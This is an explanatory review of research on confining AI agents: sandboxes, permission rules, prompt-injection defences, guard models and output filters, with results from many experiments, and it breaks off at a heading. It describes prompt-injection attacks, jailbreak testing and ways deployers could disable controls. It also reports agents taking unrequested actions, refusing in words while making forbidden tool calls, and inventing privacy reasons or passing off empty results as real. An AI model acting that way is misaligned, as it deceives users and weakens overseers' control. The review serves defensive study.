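Companies that build their own agents often use a developer kit or a cloud service. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 22, 2026. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, included a sandbox with its own file system, shell and snapshots. Customers of Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers, used Amazon's access-management service to limit what tools could reach and had to supply their own sandbox. Ansari concluded that only OpenAI offered its own sandbox. That conclusion now looks too narrow, because Anthropic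 runs both the agent and the sandbox in its hosted service, Managed Agents. Ansari also covered Amazon in less depth than the other three, so the finding about Bedrock calls for some caution.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud services, has access to customers' live systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026), two of the engineers behind it, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describe how they constrain it. They give the agent narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and a person approves changes. After a year in production, they considered these measures only a partial solution, because someone who has to approve every meaningful action is still doing the work of operating the system. They now assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, and they put the controls in the software around it, because an agent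 may need only one tool call to get past a control within its reach.

Documentation describes what a product offers, but customers may have turned on much less. None of these makers' pages gives the share of customers who use a sandbox. Defaults are the best available clue because many people never change them. Judging by the defaults, much of Claude Code's use on personal computers probably relies on permission prompts alone. Logging may also go unused. Codex can export a log of tool calls and approvals, but the export is off by default and leaves out the text of users' prompts unless the company chooses to include it.

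Documentation also goes out of date quickly. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings file could override a user's decision to forbid commands from running again outside the sandbox. A company running an older version has weaker protection than the current documentation describes. Anthropic's figures of 93 and 84 percent are more informative than a list of features because they come from actual use. However, Anthropic did not publish how many users or what kinds of task they cover.

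### What researchers have studied

Rashidi's July 2026 survey covers 39 papers published since 2023, 31 of them in 2025 and 2026. Rashidi checked each paper's title, authors and main claim against its abstract but did not repeat any experiments. The survey sorts the papers into 17 categories by the mechanism they study. Six papers cover access control, six test whether agents can break out of their limits, and five cover isolation. Two cover identity and credential delegation, and one covers records of execution.

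Rashidi traces most of this work to four problems. Models read instructions and data as the same kind of text. Systems check a permission, a file or a tool once and then rely on the result indefinitely, although what they checked may change. Rules determine whether an agent may ever take a certain kind of action, but not whether the user wants it now. Finally, researchers test their defences against attacks they designed themselves, which is a weakness of the evidence more than of the agents.

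The invoice fraud involves both mistaking data for instructions and the difference between what is permitted and what is wanted. According to Rashidi, no category of research addresses more than two of the four problems. Isolation addresses none of them, but it limits the damage whatever the cause.

The survey also identifies five gaps. The most important for anyone choosing controls is that none of the five isolation papers or six access-control papers compares its system with one of the other kind on a shared set of attacks. A company with a limited budget therefore cannot learn from this research whether to spend it on virtual machines or on better permission rules, or how much it would gain from having both.

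A permission rule can stop the payment in the invoice fraud and a virtual machine cannot, so choosing between them there requires no experiment. The choice is harder for an agent that runs unfamiliar code, where both kinds of control might stop the same attack. Anthropic sensibly recommends combining them, but bases this on general security practice and its own experience. Rashidi proposes testing a few systems of each kind against an existing collection of attacks.

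Designers of new defences also do not test them against the weaknesses that other researchers have found in real lists of forbidden commands. Research on files and web pages that change after a check has developed separately from research on MCP tools that change after approval. In both cases the earlier check is out of date, and checking again just before use might help.

Rashidi also found that every paper on enforcement assumes the policy is correct. The remaining gap is that none of the access-control papers deals with actions that the agent has permission to take but that nobody requested. In one study in the survey, the share of runs in which Claude Code took such actions rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent when the prompt no longer stated the limits of the task.

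Part of this evidence is indirect, because Rashidi infers some of the gaps from the absence of citations and shared tests. The search was also not exhaustive, and Rashidi accepts that it may have missed other papers in categories where it found only one. The survey's small counts for work on identity and records are probably too low, because the listed search terms include "sandbox" and "access control" but nothing about identity or auditing. Still, the survey suggests that researchers who study how to confine agents seldom consider what an outsider could verify afterwards.

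Even the one paper on records is of little use to an outsider. Its system, Agent-Sentry, learns an agent's normal sequences of actions and flags departures from them, and Rashidi reports its success as the share of attacks stopped. That is useful to the company running the agent, but it would not help a supplier establish who authorised a payment.

### Who has to cooperate

Ansari's taxonomy, from September 2026, covers what government regulators could require once a model is in use, whereas most existing AI rules apply to training. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms, of which six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven restrict the system. They include several of the controls above, such as output filters, permission policies and sandboxes.

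Ansari rated 15 of the 20 as deployable now, two as two to three years away, two as needing five to ten years of research, and one as speculative. "Deployable" here requires only that at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in production, even if the complete mechanism that a regulator would need does not exist. For example, Ansari counts signed tool calls as deployable. Anthropic and Google attach a cryptographic signature to parts of a model's output, which lets their own systems confirm, when the text comes back, that the model wrote it. But Ansari notes that the signature does not let an outsider verify where a tool call came from. A bank that receives a payment request could not use it to identify the agent.

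The ratings are one author's judgements. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) of 0.74 when small disagreements are given less weight, and 0.53 when all disagreements count equally. With only seven items, neither figure is precise. In both disagreements, the second rater was more cautious by one step. One of them concerned signed tool calls, so even the limited claim for that mechanism is open to dispute.

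Ansari then rated each mechanism against opponents with low, medium or high capability. The opponent could be the model's developer, the deployer that runs it as a service, the user, or somebody who retrains it. The mechanisms do best against users. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against a user with low capability, six against one with medium capability and three against one with high capability. Against a deployer, nine are adequate at low capability, two at medium and none at high. Most of the controls run on the deployer's systems, so a capable deployer can switch them off or move the model to other machines.

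Ansari considers two mechanisms adequate against a deployer with medium capability, signed tool calls and attestation. In attestation, protected hardware produces proof of which model and software are running. None of the four companies offered attestation for ordinary requests to its models, but Ansari rated it as if they did. Signed tool calls are therefore the only one of the two mechanisms in actual use, and the two raters disagreed on them.

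These judgements are based on how each mechanism works, not on the results of attacks. The most capable deployer Ansari considers is a state, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary companies. The company that runs the accounts agent can change the agent's sandbox settings, permission rules and log, so a supplier would have to trust the company on all three.

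## Experiments on sandboxes and permission rules

Many agents load all their tools into one prompt, so text from one tool can change how the model uses another. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) tested an alternative in which each app, such as an email or cloud storage service, gets its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central program routes the user's requests, and apps can exchange data only through it, in fixed formats and with the user's permission. For comparison, the researchers also built a system with the same features but no isolation.

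Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks, about two thirds of them from another group's benchmark and the rest from their own additions to it. Without isolation, 20.2 percent succeeded. With isolation, an attack could succeed only if the user approved a permission request. These requests appeared in 7.6 percent of the attacks, always with a warning. A user who refused every request would have stopped every attack, but one who approved them all might have let most of that 7.6 percent succeed. The study counted warnings but did not test how people respond to them, which matters a great deal given Anthropic's findings on approval fatigue.

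Isolation also prevented a leak that involved no attacker. A user told a medical app about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The system without isolation passed the health details to the travel app, while the isolated one asked for permission first.

Isolation added less than 30 percent to the response time for 75.73 percent of ordinary requests, and accuracy stayed the same. Requests that needed many apps slowed down much more, and the two that needed 10 or more took an average of 127 seconds instead of 58. The speed test approved permission requests automatically, so these times don't include waiting for a person to respond. In a sample of requests, the isolated system also cost 1.85 times as much to run. The experiment used GPT-4, so the absolute times and prices are out of date, but the extra planning steps that caused the slowdown are part of the design.

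### Limiting a browser agent's requests

Browser agents are harder to restrict because they act through clicks and keystrokes. A click at one point on the screen might open an email on one page and delete it on another. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that checks the web requests these clicks produce. It relies on a list of what each kind of request does, which the website's developers would write. A language model picks the narrowest set of ready-made policies for the user's task, the user confirms them, and the extension blocks any request they don't allow.

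To test the extension, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. They limited the agent to reading and writing issues (reports of bugs and other tasks) on the code-hosting site GitLab. They then ran 12 scripts that attempted actions such as deleting a project or stealing an access token, and the extension blocked all 12. Pages took 7.25 to 15 percent longer to load, depending on the length of the list.

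All 12 attacks required an action that the policy forbade, so the test shows only that the extension enforces its policy. The benchmark also includes attacks on Reddit in which the agent is allowed to post a comment but the text of the comment is harmful. Meng and colleagues left those out and acknowledge that the extension cannot prevent misuse of permitted actions. An accounts agent that pays through the bank's website could still send the 4,800 dollars to the fraudster unless the policy also checked the payee.

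### Checking each payment against a passport

The Open Agent Passport is a proposed standard for checks of this kind. The passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. Before each tool call, the harness runs ordinary code that compares the call with the passport and refuses anything the passport does not allow. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) reports that the comparison takes a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

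Uchibeke, founder of the company that develops the software, tested it in a public contest where people tried to talk a banking agent into making payments. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 percent) at the easiest level and in none of 879 at the hardest. A 5,000-dollar prize went unclaimed.

The drop from 74.6 percent to zero is weak evidence for the check, because the check ran at both levels. At the easiest level the passport allowed payments to anyone, and at the hardest it allowed none, which prevents payments to fraudsters but makes the agent useless to an accounts department. Contestants also chose which levels to attempt, so the two groups may have differed. The zero result also depends on the harness always running the check, no attacker controlling the harness, and the signing keys staying secret.

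For a fairer comparison, a follow-up experiment in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. At the three middle levels, the passport allowed payments to one or three named recipients. Without the check, money went to somebody else in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this never happened in 69,297 runs, although the agent made permitted payments in 25,370 of them.

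The models alone paid a forbidden recipient in only 0.18 percent of runs, and five of the 14 never did. Nearly half of the 140 failures came from one contestant's session. Runs from the same session resemble each other, so zero failures in 69,297 runs is weaker evidence than it would be if the runs were independent. Uchibeke calculates that this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.38 percent per session.

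A program that compares a payee with a short list should score zero, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It included no honest payment requests, so it could not measure a false-positive rate. No one judged whether the payments to permitted recipients were legitimate. For the accounts agent, the check would stop the 4,800-dollar payment, but it would also stop a payment to an honest supplier who had changed banks.

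### Withdrawing a permission when a subtask ends

A permission that is appropriate when granted can become dangerous later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests PORTICO, which withdraws a coding agent's permissions as each subtask ends. In one task, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. A written contract lists a second file that the agent may request, and PORTICO issues a token for that file when the agent asks. The token stops working once the tests pass. The agent cannot extend or end a permission by claiming that it has finished, because PORTICO accepts only events that other software or a person has confirmed.

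To isolate the effect of withdrawing tokens, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that issued the same tokens at the same moments but never withdrew them. The agent completed all 10 runs with each version, so withdrawal did not prevent it from finishing these tasks. When the agent later tried to reuse an old token, PORTICO blocked it in all 10 runs and the other version allowed it in all 10, a result that follows almost directly from the design.

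On other tasks, PORTICO lowered the completion rate. Over 37 coding tasks, each run five times, the agent finished 87 percent of runs with PORTICO and 97 percent with a fixed list of permissions. However, it went outside the contract in 8 percent of runs with the fixed list and in none with PORTICO. When the agent had only PORTICO's starting permissions and could not request more, it finished 21 percent of runs.

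The result of zero contract violations should be interpreted with caution, because the scoring program identified violations using the same contract that PORTICO enforced. A mistake in the contract would not show up in the results. Santos-Grueiro avoided this problem in some of the expired-token tests by scoring them from separate files that PORTICO never read.

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. An agent with unrestricted access violated the contract in every run of the 17 scenarios built around tempting but forbidden resources, but it never did so in 14 tasks on real open-source projects, even with unrestricted access. The scenarios are a reasonable way to test enforcement, but they cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary programming work needs it.

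### Holding an action until more is known

Strict rules block legitimate work as well as attacks, and the experiments in *Kairos* measure how much. Kairos runs the agent in a microVM and can hold a doubtful action while the agent continues working. It writes file changes to a temporary copy and delays outgoing requests, giving the agent a placeholder reply where it can. A policy releases an action immediately if the values that determine its effect, such as a payee's address, come from a source the operator trusts. A second language model decides whether to release other actions, and it can take into account what the agent did next.

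The main test used AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 prompt-injection cases. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1 percent of tasks with Kairos and 82.7 percent without it, a difference that may be due to chance because each configuration ran only once. A strict version that refused every doubtful action was about as secure but completed only 42.7 percent. The second model therefore recovered about half of the agent's useful work without measurably reducing security. It also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) by 17.7 percent in runs without attacks.

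Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used a model to rewrite each injection over six rounds. The success rate was then 8.8 percent, compared with 52.4 percent against an undefended agent. The attacks that still succeeded were in tasks where the user had told the agent to act on a document, and the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

Paying an invoice is this kind of task. Kairos would probably hold the $4,800 payment because the account number came from an email, but the second model would then have to judge the payment from the same misleading invoice. Kairos can also leave these decisions to a person.

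The attack tests used AgentDojo, whose tools are simulated inside a program, so an adapter converted each tool call into the kind of event that Kairos would receive at the boundary of its virtual machine. The results therefore measure the policy and the second model, but not how well the real boundary would contain an attack.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a record of where each value came from with a check of each action's effects against the user's request. In tests on eight benchmarks with three models, the system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. However, 31 percent of attacks still succeeded on one benchmark with an OpenAI model. In a test with an attacker who adapted to the defence, none of 30 attacks succeeded, while 21 succeeded without the defence. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against the defence could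 still be as high as 11 percent.

PACE has mathematical guarantees, but the full set applies only to a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can let an action through after one of its two checks has blocked it. A single installation therefore may not offer both the full guarantees and the measured performance. Task completion fell by less than three percentage points across the full benchmarks, but in a smaller set of cases that Li and colleagues used to compare the system's components, it halved on one benchmark, from 66.7 to 33.3 percent.

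### Permitted actions that nobody requested

Suppose a coding agent is allowed to edit any file in a project, and a developer asks it to fix one function. If the agent also deletes files that look obsolete, it has broken no rule, and no attacker is involved.

In the study from Rashidi's survey, the rate at which Claude Code took unrequested actions like this rose to 17.1 percent when the prompt no longer stated the limits of the task. The experiment changed only what the agent knew about those limits, so its permissions did not cause the rise.

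The practical lesson is to state the limits in the prompt, which takes little effort. But an injected instruction might override them, as it can any guidance in a prompt. A PORTICO contract enforces the limits in code, but someone has to write them for each task. PACE derives them from the user's request, so it helps only to the extent that the request is specific. If a manager tells the accounts agent to "deal with this month's invoices", it is unclear whether the agent may also update a supplier's bank details.

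### Why the results are hard to compare

Experiments that share a benchmark can still give very different results. Both *Kairos* and Li and colleagues used AgentDojo to test CaMeL, an earlier defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program so that outside text cannot change the plan. *Kairos* reported an attack success rate of at most 0.4 percent with all three of its models. Li and colleagues reported 0.32 percent with one model, 28 percent with another and 36 percent with a third. The two studies used different models, and Li and colleagues reported the worst result from several groups of attacks, whereas *Kairos* used one kind of attack. A company could easily choose the wrong defence by comparing headline figures from separate papers.

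Who designs the attacks matters too. Meng and colleagues wrote their own scripts, and Santos-Grueiro designed most of PORTICO's tests. The contest attacks are more convincing in this respect, because the attackers wanted to win prize money. Independent testing can produce very different results, as it did for the real command blocklists in Rashidi's survey, most of which proved fragile.

The scoring method can also introduce errors. Uchibeke counted forbidden payments directly from the agent's tool calls and also had two language models judge the transcripts. One of the judges missed more than a third of the payments found by the direct count. Experiments that rely on a single model as judge could contain errors of that size, especially where the harm is in a message's wording and can't be counted directly.

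Rashidi's point that researchers assume the policy is correct holds for most of these experiments. Meng and colleagues are a partial exception because they tested how well models choose a policy. Three models picked the correct set of ready-made policies for at least 94 percent of tasks. But on 32 shopping tasks where the models also had to fill in values such as a spending limit, they got everything right only 81 to 97 percent of the time. If a PORTICO contract wrongly allows a file, the system will allow it too. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two authors would write the same one, so what the system would cost a company remains largely unknown.

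## Experiments on output filters

Permission rules can block specific payees and files, but nobody can list every email that would reveal private information. Developers use filters for this kind of harm, which check each text as the agent produces it.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

The simplest filter is a pattern rule, which searches for fixed words or formats, such as digits arranged like a bank account number. It takes almost no compute to run, but it misses wording its author didn't expect. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) wrote a rule to catch agents that invent a privacy or security reason for failing at a task. The rule searches for phrases such as "not authorized" in replies that follow an empty tool result. In 396 replies it raised no false alarms, but it missed the only genuine case because the model had worded its excuse differently.

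A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It can recognise harm in unfamiliar wording, but running a second model on every text costs money.

Many filters score text and block anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this trade-off for PIGuard, a classifier that looks for prompt injections. PIGuard screens what tools return to the agent rather than what the agent writes, but the same trade-off applies. At its standard threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injections in one test and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the harmless tool results. When the threshold was raised so that it flagged only 1 percent of harmless results, it caught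 2.1 percent of the injections.

Some filters score only the finished reply. Others score the text every few words while the model is still generating it, so they can stop a reply partway, but their decisions are based on incomplete text.

A filter that reads only prose also misses tool calls, and blocking the agent's final message does not reverse a payment the agent has already made. Mou, Xue and colleagues therefore trained a guard model in *ToolSafe* to judge each tool call before the harness runs it.

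### Screening for dangerous knowledge

Some of the best published results come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making a banned chemical weapon. Anthropic used the constitution to generate training examples for two classifiers, one that checked users' prompts and one that checked the model's replies as it wrote them.

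According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also needed 23.7 percent more computing power and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each reply together with the prompt because some replies look harmless on their own. This change alone made the filter use 50 percent more compute than the first version, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage that uses little compute.

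The first stage is a probe that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. It then averages the scores over recent words so that one odd word does not trigger it. This takes very little extra computing because the model has already produced the activations. If the average passes a threshold, a separate guard model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, counting the probe's score slightly more.

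Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the guard model, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent. The system cost about 40 times less to run than the guard model that read every exchange in full, and Anthropic puts its total cost at roughly 1 percent of computing costs. The probe and the guard model together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and their errors were less correlated than those of two guard models.

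Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent came from changes other than the new design, probably including a new threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older type of system with a newly chosen threshold, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system. They found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight test questions. On the rebuilt older system, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The new system's rate is lower, but the difference could be due to chance because only one weakness was found. The evidence for the cost savings is much stronger.

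Filtering is easier for these classifiers than for a filter on an accounts agent. They cover one narrow subject, and the harm is in the text itself, where Anthropic could describe it in written rules. A request to pay 4,800 dollars contains no harmful text. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, even a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent would produce about five false alerts for every genuine one.

### Guard models on agent tasks

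Guard models do much worse on agents' work than on ordinary harmful text. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 of them on 79,331 samples, including threats, hate speech and health misinformation. The best, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, caught 83.97 percent of the harmful samples. *ASEval* (2026) used a Qwen guard model twice that size to monitor agents under attack. The model caught between 3.3 and 17.8 percent of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 2.7 to 5.2 percent of harmless conversations, so at worst it did little better than flagging at random.

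Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, caught only 2.7 to 5.6 percent of harmful runs in the same study. In an experiment by Ray, it caught 54 percent of the injections in the AgentDojo benchmark and wrongly blocked 10 percent of harmless cases. On a curated set of violations, it caught 85 percent at a similar false-positive rate. Its detection rate on agent tasks differed about tenfold between two tests, and a company could not predict from either figure how well the model would work on its own agents.

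Liu's comparison of injection detectors is more useful because it shows why results vary so much. It covers 15 detectors from various makers and two general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. Liu took the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and ran the calls without a model. The tool outputs were harmless by construction. Liu then planted injections and ran the same calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code with injections inserted.

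The table gives figures for five of the 17 systems. The false-positive rates use each detector's standard threshold, and the detection rates use the threshold at which that detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts.

| System | Parameters | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 184 million | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
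| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 279 million | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 308 million | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 8 billion | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every AgentDojo injection at that threshold. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA texts. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of the attacks in its training data and 55.8 percent of the others, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, whose training data included instructions planted in documents and tool results, scored highest on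 both agent benchmarks.

One false alarm can stop an agent's whole task by blocking a tool result. PIGuard gave the highest possible injection score to a message containing only "Password updated." At its standard threshold, it would have stopped 59.8 percent of AgentDojo tasks without an attack. Across all 15 detectors, false-positive rates on agents' tool results ranged from zero to over 90 percent. A detector's rate on ordinary emails and web pages poorly predicted its rate on tool results, but detectors with high rates on one agent benchmark usually had high rates on the other. A company can measure a detector's false-positive rate with little effort by running the detector on past tool results from its own agents.

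The two judges, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, caught fewer injections than the best small detectors, even though the judges knew what the user had asked for. But Liu tried only one wording of the judges' instructions and chose every threshold on the test data, which inflates every system's results. Attackers who adapt to a particular filter generally succeed more often than fixed test attacks do, so all these detection rates are best cases. Even a perfect injection detector would pass an invoice that just states a false account number, because the invoice contains no injection.

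Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, tested filters on the agent's own tool calls. They took more than 1,000 successful runs and edited one step of each to introduce a fault, such as passing a secret key to a weather tool. Thirteen general-purpose models consistently found more faults than seven specialised guard models. A model's performance correlated strongly (0.79) with its skill at handling structured data and hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks. This is partly because seven of the 12 fault types are technical errors, such as calling a tool that does not exist, and a model could spot these without any idea of harm. Still, a guard model has to understand a tool call to judge it, and training on conversations evidently does not teach that well.

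Training on agents' runs helps, though not always with the decision that matters. *StepGuard* (2026) reports on AgentDoG, a guard model for agents that was better than the model it was built from at judging complete runs but worse at judging single steps. Only a judgement on the single step can arrive in time to stop a payment. StepGuard itself, trained for single steps, reached an F1 score of 84.1 there. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and has a maximum of 100.)

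Many agent failures are omissions, which give an output filter nothing to inspect. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models as agents and found that 52 to 57 percent of the stronger models' failures were failures to make a tool call that the task required. For example, an accounts agent might pay an invoice without first looking up the supplier's record, and each call it does make may look correct. Three guardrails built for the benchmark recovered a modest 19.9 percent of failures, with a low false-positive rate of 0.5 percent.

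### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Companies that screen only an agent's prose rely on its words matching its actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether the two match in six leading models from early 2026, three American (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and three Chinese (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). The models acted as agents in six regulated fields (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure), with four or five simulated tools in each.

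Each field had seven scenarios that pushed the model towards a forbidden action, five of which used known jailbreak techniques, and two legitimate scenarios for comparison. Cartagena and Teixeira tried three system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. One was neutral, one told the model to verify that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools freely. The user either named the tool or only described the goal. There was either no permission policy, one that recorded forbidden calls without blocking them, or one that blocked them. They ran each combination three times, which produced 17,420 usable runs.

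Ordinary code scored the tool calls and the text separately. A run was safe in its tool calls if the model attempted no forbidden call. It was safe in its text if the final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data the researchers had planted in the tools' results. A run that was safe in its text but not in its tool calls counted as a "gap", and a run with both a forbidden call and planted data in the reply counted as a leak. In one pharmaceutical run, for example, the model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but had also called tools to query clinical data and export a document with forbidden settings.

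Even with the safety-reinforced system prompt, about 5 percent of the runs that tempted the model had a gap (219 of roughly 4,500), including some from each of the six models. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of these runs and two in the other 52. Legal scenarios accounted for 108 of the 219, although models attempted relatively few forbidden calls in that field overall. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that the language of privilege and confidentiality readily triggers a written refusal without stopping the call.

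Refusals were least informative for GPT-5.2 under the prompt that encouraged tool use. It attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79.3 percent). Under the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7.2 percent of the runs in which it refused.

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. The tool calls come before the final reply, so a model may have fetched the records and then declined to pass them on. That would at least keep the data from the user, but it would not stop a payment, which has already gone through by the time the model writes its refusal.

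Gaps were also a small part of the problem, because models often made the forbidden call without refusing. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs and the other five models in 21 to 33 percent. The safety-reinforced prompt raised these rates to between 38 and 95 percent. Claude led largely because it made no tool calls in 74 percent of the neutral runs. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time.

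Every scenario was designed to elicit a forbidden action, so these are not failure rates for everyday work. The scoring was also strict. In most fields, any call to a tool that returned sensitive data counted as forbidden, even though a model might reasonably expect a real tool to check the user's permissions. In one run, Claude identified the jailbreak and then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would determine whether it was allowed. The permission policy blocked that attempt, but when no policy was active, the tools returned everything.

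Blocking forbidden calls and redacting personal data reduced leaks for every model, by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt, but did not eliminate them. GLM-4.7 had the largest reduction, yet if recording alone made no difference, its published averages imply that roughly a third of its runs still leaked data.

Enforcement had no detectable effect on how many runs included a forbidden attempt, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches bad actions without changing the model's behaviour. However, the design made any other result unlikely, because a model learned about the policy only when it blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. The experiment leaves open whether models would attempt forbidden actions less often if they knew about the policy beforehand,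 or after it had blocked several of their calls.

The rules also flagged 3.8 percent of the 3,887 legitimate runs. DeepSeek accounted for most of the flagged runs and Claude for none. In one case, DeepSeek found the single setting the user asked about and then requested the entire configuration.

### The same request with and without tools

The GAP benchmark compares a model's words and actions within one run. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model that refuses a request in chat will carry it out when it has tools. Its 2,304 prompts come in matched sets of three and cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set presents the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Code checks the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as submitting a trade without the required approval.

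The five models, all with downloadable weights, refused between 44 and 76 percent of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools and ordinary wording, they made an unsafe call on 10 to 52 percent of the requests they had refused. With adversarial wording, the highest rate was 66 percent, for Qwen3-14B. System prompts that stressed safety narrowed this gap between chat and tool behavior but did not close it. Compared with a neutral system prompt, they reduced it from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3.

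The 66 percent is not comparable with the 5 percent from the GAP benchmark, because a model can count towards the 66 percent without ever refusing and acting in the same run. The matching is also imperfect, since the versions with tools told the model to use particular tools, and this change in wording may account for part of the difference. The models are also smaller than the ones companies would normally use for important work. Still, the experiment shows that a refusal rate measured in chat is poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model will behave, which matters because developers mostly report safety as chat refusal rates.

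Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had found a pattern of activations associated with refusing. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. In all five, its strength helped to predict unsafe calls. Given one safe run and one unsafe run, it identified the unsafe one 76 to 86 percent of the time. When the researchers restored the pattern to the strength it has in chat, some unsafe calls disappeared, mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. Strengthening it further nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at levels that also suppressed legitimate tool use or spoiled the output. The pattern could therefore be useful as an alarm, much like Anthropic's probe, but adjusting it is a crude way to prevent unsafe calls.

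### Refusals with a false reason

A refusal can also mislead when nothing harmful has happened. Singh gave four models 30 routine office requests, such as fetching a customer's profile, and 12 simulated tools that reported success but returned empty, incomplete or garbled results. The honest reply is that the system returned no usable data.

With a neutral system prompt, the models gave such a reply in 43.2 percent of 396 valid runs. In 56.6 percent they presented the bad result as if it were real, which Singh calls fabrication. That label is too harsh for some cases, such as Singh's example of a reply that no profile data is available for a user, which is a natural reading of an empty result. Singh also describes models reporting a balance of zero because the balance is missing, which is much more serious.

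Only one reply (0.25 percent) gave an invented restriction as the reason. Singh then added two sentences to the system prompt telling the model to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information, and such replies rose to 15 of 380 (3.95 percent). In one, a model asked for a patient's allergy history replied that privacy and security protocols prevented access, although no such protocol existed and the tool had returned nothing. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records, and none involved financial or inventory tools.

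The increase is larger than chance would explain, but 15 cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the models (two versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3) are old. A person who reviewed the cases without knowing the automatic judge's labels agreed with all but one of them. The word "false" is also open to argument, since the new prompt mentioned restricted information and a model might sincerely treat medical records as restricted. But the model had already requested the record and didn't get it because the tool was broken.

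The practical harm for the company is that staff may mistake a fault for a safeguard. If the connection to the supplier file is broken but the accounts agent responds that it cannot show a supplier's bank details for security reasons, a clerk may stop looking, and nobody repairs the connection. A filter that treats refusals as safe will pass the message, and a report that counts refusals as prevented harm will include it. Comparing the stated reason with the tool's actual result would expose the problem. Singh's keyword rule is based on this idea.

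### Harm that no single output shows

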